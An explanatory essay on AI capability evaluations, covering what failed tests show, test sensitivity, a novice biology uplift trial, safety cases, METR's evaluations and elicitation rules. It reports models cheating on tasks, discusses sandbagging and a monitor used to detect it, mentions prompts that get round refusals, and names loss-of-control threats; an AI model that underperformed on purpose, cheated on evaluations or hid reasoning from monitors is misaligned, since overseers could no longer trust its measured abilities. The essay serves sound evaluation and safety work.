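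Even the lower bound needs care, because an evaluator observes scores, not true success rates. Suppose the engineer compares ten prompts on 20 quarters each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. With the luckiest prompt, the model will typically get 13 or 14 quarters right. She should retest that prompt on new quarters before reporting that the model can get two in three right.

Gwern Branwen writes in his *Epigrams*: "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling here means drawing answers from a model.) For example, GPT-3 had been public for several months before researchers discovered that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning (Bowman, 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). Anyone who had tested it on such problems before then had left out a method that any user could have tried.

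Another saying on Branwen's page is "Absence of evidence is evidence of absence." The two are compatible because a failed test can't prove that an ability is missing, but it makes the ability less likely if the test would probably have found it.

### How much a failure lowers the probability

The sensitivity of a test, s, is the probability that it detects a capability that is really there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and suppose that the test never passes a model that lacks it. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the capability anyway:

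p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The top line is the chance that the model has the capability and the test missed it. The bottom line adds the chance that the model never had it. The results for some values of p and s are:

| Probability before the test | After failing a test with sensitivity 0.3 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
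| 90% | 86% | 64% | 31% |

A quick try with a chatbot might have a sensitivity of 0.3 for a difficult task. If the chatbot fails, someone who began undecided should become only slightly more doubtful that the capability exists. They should become much more doubtful after a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.95.

The table also shows why a failed test often doesn't end an argument. A sceptic who starts at 10% and an enthusiast who starts at 90% can see the same failure on a test with a sensitivity of 0.8, reason correctly, and end up at 2% and 64%. They could argue about their starting points, which should depend on evidence such as how similar models have done, but running a more sensitive test would usually be more productive.

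False positives barely change these figures. If the test wrongly passes one in ten models that lack the capability, perhaps because they can look up the answers, the 17% in the middle of the table rises to 18%.

Running more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have a capability, and each test has a sensitivity of 0.5. If the model fails one test, that probability falls to 33%. Two independent tests would both miss a real capability a quarter of the time, so failing both lowers the probability to 20%, and failing ten lowers it to about 0.1%. If the tests share every flaw, the probability stays at 33% however many the model fails, because a model that fails the first is bound to fail the rest.

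Real tests fall somewhere between fully independent checks and exact repeats. If ten journalists each paste the same records into the same free chatbot, they have come close to running one test ten times. A second test is more informative if it changes whatever might have caused the first failure.

### When the model never succeeds

Sampling error also limits what a negative result rules out. Suppose the engineer runs one method 30 times on the same quarter's records and gets no correct answers. The method's true success rate might be zero, or just low enough that 30 failures in a row would be unsurprising. If the rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − r)^30. This equals 5% when r is about 9.5%, which is the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate.

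At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing every time. One success is enough if they can check answers automatically.

After n failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Someone who can make 5,000 attempts at a task would still be very likely to succeed at least once at a rate of 0.1%, so supporting a claim that they would fail takes more than 3,000 runs.

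It also matters whether the evaluator repeats one task or tries many. Thirty attempts at one task bound the success rate on that task, while one attempt at each of 30 tasks bounds the average success rate over tasks of that kind. A model that always succeeded on one task in 20 and never on the rest would still have a 21% chance of failing all 30.

More runs reduce sampling error but don't fix a flawed method. If the scaffold cuts off the last page of the sales records, the model will fail just as reliably in 3,000 runs as in 30.

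### Estimating sensitivity

The Bayesian calculation depends on s, which researchers can't determine from the failed test. The most direct way to estimate s is to run the same test on models known to have the ability. Password-locked models work for this because researchers know what each one can do with the password.

Suppose the evaluator's methods recover the hidden ability in 18 of 20 such models. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the evaluator initially gave a new model a 50% chance of having the ability, failing to find it would lower that chance to somewhere between 1% and 24%. The true sensitivity may also be lower, since deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover.

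Easier versions of the task can check the set-up with less work. If the model can work out the tax from one page of sales but not from ten, it can evidently read the file, follow the instructions and give its answer in the right format, so a fault in those parts of the set-up can't be the reason for the failure. The reason could still be something that matters only for long records, such as a limit on how much text the scaffold passes on. If the model fails on one page too, the set-up is the first thing to check.

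Evaluators can also check whether their test could register a higher score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worried that the remaining tasks might be broken or unfair, so it calculated the score of a hypothetical "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done on that task. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The test could therefore have registered a higher score, but the gap overstates how much higher, because the composite takes the luckiest result on each task and may include some runs in which an agent cheated.

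A second team can also try to beat the first team's score. If it does so easily, the first test had low sensitivity. METR did something similar in 2024 with ten failed GPT-4o runs. It patched the faults, let the agent continue, and reported that four of the runs then succeeded. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, but METR concluded that more elicitation might overcome a meaningful fraction of the failures.

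A second team's failure to improve the score is evidence only if the team was capable of improving it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the evaluators read the records of their failed pilot runs and then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. The model relied too heavily on a single run and changed rules throughout, and none of its changes seemed to address the main problems. The evaluators would have been wrong to conclude from this that the scaffold could not be improved.

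Testers should read the failures before drawing conclusions from a negative result. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on building tests for a particular application, reports that a network outage, not the model, caused 109 of the failures in its records. It also reports that an empty submission outscored the AI agent on every published headline metric, and recommends scoring an agent that does nothing before trusting a metric. A low score is weak evidence about ability if doing nothing scores higher than doing the job.

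### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Safety researchers worry that a language model could help a beginner learn dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of whether this happens. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that use skills with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

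The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). This result doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices in a laboratory.

The trial was not sensitive enough to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. Using the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

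These figures are the trial's statistical power, and they can stand in for s in the formula above. If someone thought before the trial that the models were equally likely to double the odds or make no difference, they should still give the doubling a probability of about 39% after the result, ignoring false positives. If the alternative was a tripling, they should give it 21%. This is only a rough guide, because real effects aren't limited to two sizes, but it shows that the headline comparison settled little.

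Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The same people took these steps one after another, so the 21 results are not independent pieces of evidence.

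The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' average success on tasks like these by more than about 2.6. This is useful to know because an increase of that size would matter to anyone planning for biological risks. But the interval includes a doubling, no effect, and a small reduction.

The result is also an average over people who used the models very differently. Participants got four hours of general training, and their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Some of them may have missed help that a more skilled user would have got. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did no better, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

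The models are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. Nobody fine-tuned the models or built a scaffold for the work, and Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be an appropriate estimate of worst-case risk.

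Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be elsewhere. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. So even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could do such work alone.

### The cyber inability safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a model can use results like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might make what it calls an inability argument, that a model is too weak at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The paper offers the template as a proof of concept and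 does not assess a particular model.

The template divides the conclusion into smaller claims and lists "defeaters", which are ways in which a claim might fail. In simplified form, the premises and the main objections are:

1. The developer can test for familiar kinds of attack before release, and can detect and stop new kinds afterwards. But a new attack might do its damage before anyone notices. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and they can't recall one whose parameters are public.
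2. The evaluators have identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm with the model. The template's example is a technical person with no expertise in security who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help even with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so the evaluators may not know what the easiest ones are.
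3. A model that fails the test tasks can't do the real thing. The suggested tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. But a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that it does badly, and several modest skills may be more dangerous together than their separate scores suggest.
4. The danger threshold is in the right place. Evaluators set it by measuring how well people with different levels of skill do without the model. But volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers.
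5. The evaluators tested the model in the ways an attacker would use it. A person might ask it for advice, or someone with technical skills might build an agent that does much of the work itself. The template relies on experts to choose these set-ups, and they might overlook one.
6. The model scored below the threshold, and no mistake in the test explains the result. An independent review can help to establish this.
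7. The evaluators brought out as much ability as the attacker in question could. But attackers may keep their best methods to themselves, and a government may have better data for fine-tuning. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

The last premise is about sensitivity, but most of the others would be doubtful even if the evaluators had measured the model's performance perfectly. For example, an exact score wouldn't support the conclusion if they had chosen the wrong tasks.

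The template should be more cautious about inferring that a system that fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones. People who can't do the easy version of a job can rarely do the hard one, but this pattern is less reliable in AI systems. The scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game didn't improve its score on another. An evaluator who had ranked the two games by difficulty might have got the order wrong for this model.

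Goemans and colleagues account for undiscovered methods mainly by setting the threshold conservatively. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of the tasks. If the developer sets the threshold at 20% and the model scores below it, an attacker would have to find a method that adds more than 40 points. This is sensible, but it works only if the margin is wider than the elicitation gap, and the games show that the gap can exceed 90 points on a single task. A margin based on measured gains for similar models and tasks would be easier to defend than a round number.

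The template also treats every premise as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues see this as a weakness and suggest attaching probabilities to the premises. Even if each of the seven premises has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%. The other 30% is the probability that at least one premise is false, not the probability that the model is dangerous, because a model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is flawed.

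Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine three of the same assumptions: that evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. They think developers may be able to justify all three when the threat is misuse by people. Evaluators can have a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored API. In the earlier notation, the evaluators' set T then includes stronger methods than an outsider could use, so the best score they observe is much closer to an upper bound.

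They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative. Such a system might find a route that no person had considered, and that route might not require the tested skills. There is also no human attacker whose resources would limit how much elicitation is enough.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. Since they think nobody can currently justify the assumptions for autonomous systems, their rule would stop work on any system that regulators considered high-risk because of its autonomy. One can reject the halt and still accept the requirement to publish. A published list lets outsiders find the weakest assumption, which they can't do if they are told only that "the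 model did not reach the threshold".

### METR's upper bounds

A score that is still rising when evaluators run out of time is a poor estimate of a model's maximum capability. In September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason before answering. Their scores did not exceed those of the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended.

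A year later, METR was willing to give an upper bound, with conditions. Its point estimate for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the estimate might be far too low. Two other scaffolds appeared to do worse than METR's own. Raising the token budget beyond 5 million helped only modestly. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting as successes the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

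METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about things it couldn't check, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that the company had shared any technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. METR says it did not verify these statements independently.

METR then projected the trend forward to a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the two dangers it was studying, which were AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold and AI systems surviving on their own outside human control. It acknowledged that a technical breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend.

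METR's position was that the methods it had tried, and those OpenAI said it knew about, would not raise the score enough to change the decision. This is much weaker than proof that no better method exists, but it is often the most an evaluator can honestly offer, and it may be enough for a decision. Its weakest part is the reliance on OpenAI's word, because OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

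METR has since evaluated newer models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends evidence that doesn't depend on a model being incapable, such as evidence on whether a developer's own AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

### Reporting a failure

A report of a negative result should let readers work out which methods the evaluators tried and how likely those methods were to succeed. METR's evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models does much of this in a few lines. METR says it spent roughly one workday eliciting each model's capabilities, gives the token budget for each run, and warns that another scaffold might draw out much more than its own.

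The version tested also matters, particularly in tests before release. The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on o1 describes its subject as "a version of OpenAI's o1 model". A developer may continue training a model after the evaluation, so the released version may perform better.

The VERSIO-AI checklist covers the model's version, its settings and the number of runs. A report of a negative result also needs an upper bound on the success rate that allows for sampling error, some evidence of the test's sensitivity, and a mention of the obvious methods that nobody tried. For the café, the engineer could write: "In November 2026, gpt-5.4-mini, with reasoning and code execution on, failed in all 30 attempts to work out the sales tax from one café's quarterly records. We had spent five days working on the prompts and scaffold using other cafés' records. The same set-up succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts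 on a one-page version. The success rate on the full records could still be as high as about 10%. We did not try fine-tuning, other scaffolds or a larger model."

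## How much elicitation is enough, and who can do it

An evaluator can't try every elicitation method, so she needs a rule for when to stop. The standard one is to match the skill, money, time and access of the people whose use matters. METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol describe how to do the elicitation itself. An afternoon with the chatbot is enough to find out what the café owner would get from it tonight. To find out whether a criminal gang could use the same model to break into the café's bank account, the evaluator has to work about as hard as the gang would.

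### Three users of one model

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model can't help anyone break into a small company's computer network. Three kinds of people might try:

| User | What they can do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a $20 subscription | Type requests into the product and copy prompts that other people have published | The model as sold, including those published prompts |
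| A team with $200,000, two engineers and access to the API | Build a scaffold, add hacking tools, make thousands of attempts, and fine-tune if the developer sells that service | The model with the best prompts, tools and scaffold, and a fine-tuned version if the API allows it |
| A group with the model's parameters | All of this, plus unrestricted training | Fine-tuned versions, and a specialised system built around the best of them |

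Tests of what a novice can do should use real novices, because an expert would spot bad advice that a novice would follow. The trial with 153 laboratory novices came close to this, although the developers had switched off their safety classifiers. If a skilled programmer publishes a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, every subscriber, including novices, can use it the next morning.

The funded team might spend six months looking for prompts that get past the model's refusals, which is longer than most evaluators have. An evaluator can save most of that time by testing a helpful-only model. This may overstate what the team could achieve if the refusals would have held, but it is safer to assume they would fail. The evaluator can test the refusals separately.

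The group with the parameters can train the refusals away, so the evaluator has to do the same, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Each user in the table can do everything that the one above can do. In the earlier notation, the model's capability therefore can't fall from one user to the next:

C(novice) ≤ C(team) ≤ C(group with the parameters)

If novices succeed with the model, the other two groups of users could succeed as well. If the model fails with the methods of the best-equipped team, that is evidence that all three groups would fail, but a failure by novices is little evidence that the team would fail. A developer that has to consider all three groups could therefore test the team's methods first, and would need to test the others only if the model succeeded.

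The matching rule's weakness is that the evaluator has to guess who the users are and what they can do. When unsure, the evaluator should assume better-equipped users, because underestimating an attacker usually does more harm than overestimating one.

### Why open weights need a larger margin

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers when someone discovers a better way to elicit a dangerous ability. Once it publishes the parameters, other people have copies and it can no longer do this, so the safety margin in the test before release has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

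Let s be the best score in the test, D the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and g the amount by which missed or future methods could raise the score before the developer can act again. The developer needs:

s + g < D

Suppose the model scores 35%, the danger level is 60%, and new methods add ten points a year. If the developer hosts the model and retests it every six months, g is five points plus an allowance for methods that the testers missed. If it publishes the parameters, g has to cover all future gains, and the model reaches the danger level after two and a half years. Real gains are much less regular. One new scaffold could add 25 points in a week, so even a hosted model needs a wider margin than one based on the average trend.

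Repeated testing keeps g small only if the developer acts on the results and nobody has stolen the parameters. The tests also need to be repeated on fixed dates, when a new elicitation technique appears, and when there is a change in who can use the model.

An open model may also matter less as it ages, even if new methods make it more capable. By the time someone gets it to 60%, newer open models may already score higher, so the old one would add little to what an attacker can do. This is a reason to measure how much a release would add to existing risks, but a developer can't assume that stronger open models will appear, because newer models might be hosted rather than open, or have better safeguards.

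### What the rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the matching rule directly. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. The text on testing is in the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the part of the Code that applies only to the most advanced models.

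Companies that sign this chapter agree to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", where a systemic risk is a large-scale danger such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. Their tests must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect customers to use. The Code's examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing power for each answer.

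State-of-the-art methods can be much stronger or weaker than those of likely attackers. If the only plausible attacker is a novice, the developer could match that person with little work but still has to use state-of-the-art methods. Those methods may not be enough to match a government with secret techniques, and the developer may not know how to do more. Under the Code, a less advanced method is acceptable if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and scrutiny should be proportionate to the danger.

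The Code calls for a full assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout its life. A developer might set these points by time, amount of training, or changes in who can use the model. The lighter tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard, so they could miss an improvement that only a better scaffold would reveal. METR (2025) published an example framework, based partly on the Code, that sets trigger points for both full and light evaluations.

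The Code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one already judged acceptable, but it doesn't give a number. The margin matters because a model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors attempting to misuse the model". OpenAI commits to using the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". The effort should depend on the access OpenAI expects people to have, and should include, for example, fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". OpenAI regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says that it reassesses its tests as elicitation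 techniques change. Releasing an existing model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment.

OpenAI's standard therefore depends on the attackers it expects, while the Code adds a minimum that applies regardless of the attacker. The difference matters most for fine-tuning. The Code lists fine-tuning as a technique for any advanced model, but OpenAI's example involves a model whose parameters it plans to release. Someone who stole a hosted model could fine-tune it too. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, but it requires the strictest controls only for models that its tests show to be highly capable. A model that looked weak only because nobody had fine-tuned it might not get those controls.

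Neither document says how many hours or attempts are enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. An outsider who wants to know what "the high end" meant for a particular model has to look at what OpenAI published about that model.

OpenAI's wording may also change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the EU Code. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November 2026 did not include a new version. Anyone relying on the 2025 wording should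 check for a later one.

Anthropic's equivalent policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the testing practices of eight developers, including these two and OpenAI, with the Code's standard. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These practices give a model more chances to succeed, but they don't help much if the model refuses every time.

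### What outside evaluators can reach

A developer has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, so outside evaluators are a useful check. They can match an attacker only if the developer gives them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

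With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal signals, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets evaluators see and change all of those signals and control exactly how fine-tuning works. The paper combines these with the other two parts into three access levels:

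| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions | Basic facts, such as the developer's standing instructions and the topics it left out of training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also the developer's testing methods and its settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

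An evaluator with AL1 can improve the prompts, tools and scaffold but can't fine-tune the model, so a negative result is weak evidence about what the model could do for someone who can. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may suit minor updates and new models that pose little systemic risk. But the developer may not know how much risk a new model poses until someone has tested it thoroughly.

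Outside evaluators often get less than AL1. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build a new scaffold or repeat a run that went wrong. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of a period suitable for most tests, though Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe it as a requirement.

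Developers have reasons to limit access. A leaked fine-tuning method could help criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to competitors. Long evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change before testing ends.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators can also fine-tune through an API without holding the parameters. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" today, citing cases where companies have already provided fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling. However, several of these examples date from 2022 and 2023, and they concern separate kinds of access, so they don't show that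 a company has given one evaluator full AL2 access. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### METR and OpenAI's assurances

Outside evaluators sometimes have to rely on the developer's word, as METR did in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The users who mattered for the danger that AI would greatly speed up AI research were OpenAI's own researchers, who had the company's internal tools and knew its unpublished techniques. METR couldn't match them without OpenAI's help.

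METR got access to an early version on 4 November and sent OpenAI a list of questions the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November. Its assurance about sharing techniques covered only those it knew would improve performance drastically. It didn't cover techniques OpenAI hadn't discovered, or those that each helped moderately but could together produce a large gain.

METR's evaluation took two weeks, about half the period in the Code's example. On 11 November OpenAI told METR which version was final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

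METR looked for evidence that didn't depend on the assurances. It tried the model on two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%, and three of the five attempts used an early version. METR also combined its two most generous corrections, leaving out the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success, which raised the estimated horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes (interval 2 to 17.4 hours). Even the top of that range is below 20 hours, which METR still considered too short for the dangers it was studying.

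METR also checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. It examined the model's reasoning in 81 runs and found no sign of this. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, but all were false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it would probably have detected any open planning to underperform. The check is much weaker if training had taught the model to hide such reasoning. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the model to do so, but this assurance was also unverified.

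The evaluation was not fully independent either. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

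The assurances still have some value, because they show readers which facts the conclusion depends on, and a false statement could embarrass OpenAI if it were discovered later. But they are weaker than access, because METR could have tested the techniques itself if it had known about them.

### The case against testing so hard

A high score after months of engineering may be due in large part to the engineers' skill. ARC Prize bars special scaffolds for this reason, which is right when the aim is to compare how well models handle unfamiliar problems. This concern matters much less when the question is what an attacker could do, because attackers can be skilled engineers too. Matching the test to the attacker also limits how much engineering the testers may use. If the attacker is a novice with a subscription, the test shouldn't include a scaffold that took six specialists a year to build,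 unless they have published it.

A more serious problem is that thorough elicitation takes staff, computing power, time and support from the developer. But it is necessary only when someone wants to rely on a negative result. If the model succeeds early, the evaluators can stop, because they already know it has the ability. If it scores close to zero on tasks much easier than the dangerous one, a less thorough test with a wide safety margin may be enough. The cases in between take the most resources, and evaluators are also most likely to make mistakes on them.

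Heavy elicitation can also exaggerate the danger from ordinary use. Most people never build a scaffold, and success in a tidy test may not carry over to real life. METR notes that earlier AI agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Evaluators can partly address this by reporting two results, one for typical users and one for the best-equipped attacker they considered. They should also distinguish ability from risk, which also depends on how many people would try and what else they would need. Outside evaluators with more time can also correct overestimates by rerunning suspicious successes as well as failures.

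The objection is still partly right, because a developer that tests against an unrealistically strong attacker may needlessly hold back a useful model. This is a reason to choose the attacker carefully and publish the choice, so that others can dispute it.

### From the claim to the conclusion

An evaluator can put all this into practice in six steps:

1. Write down the claim, including the task, the success rate that counts and whose use of the model it concerns.
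2. If the claim is about a product, test that product with its buyers' settings. The evaluator may then state how often that version succeeded, with those settings, on that date.
3. If the claim is about AI in general, test the best specialised system and the best general-purpose model, and give the general-purpose model good prompts and tools. One genuine success shows that AI can do the task. If everything fails, the evaluator may say only that these systems failed with the methods used.
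4. If the claim is about what someone could get a model to do, list that person's skill, money, time and access. Test the product as sold for a subscriber, and add better prompts, tools and scaffolds for someone with an API. Add fine-tuning for anyone who can train the model, and a specialised system for anyone who could build one. If a method works reliably, the evaluator may conclude that people with those resources could do it too.
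5. If every method fails, estimate the sensitivity of the test and add a margin for methods that the testers missed or that someone may invent later. If the best score plus the margin reaches the danger level, the evaluator may not conclude that the model is too weak to be dangerous.
6. If it stays below that level, the evaluator may conclude that people with those resources probably couldn't get this version to do the task, and should say when to test again. For open weights, the margin has to cover as long as people might use the copies, because a later test can't undo the release.
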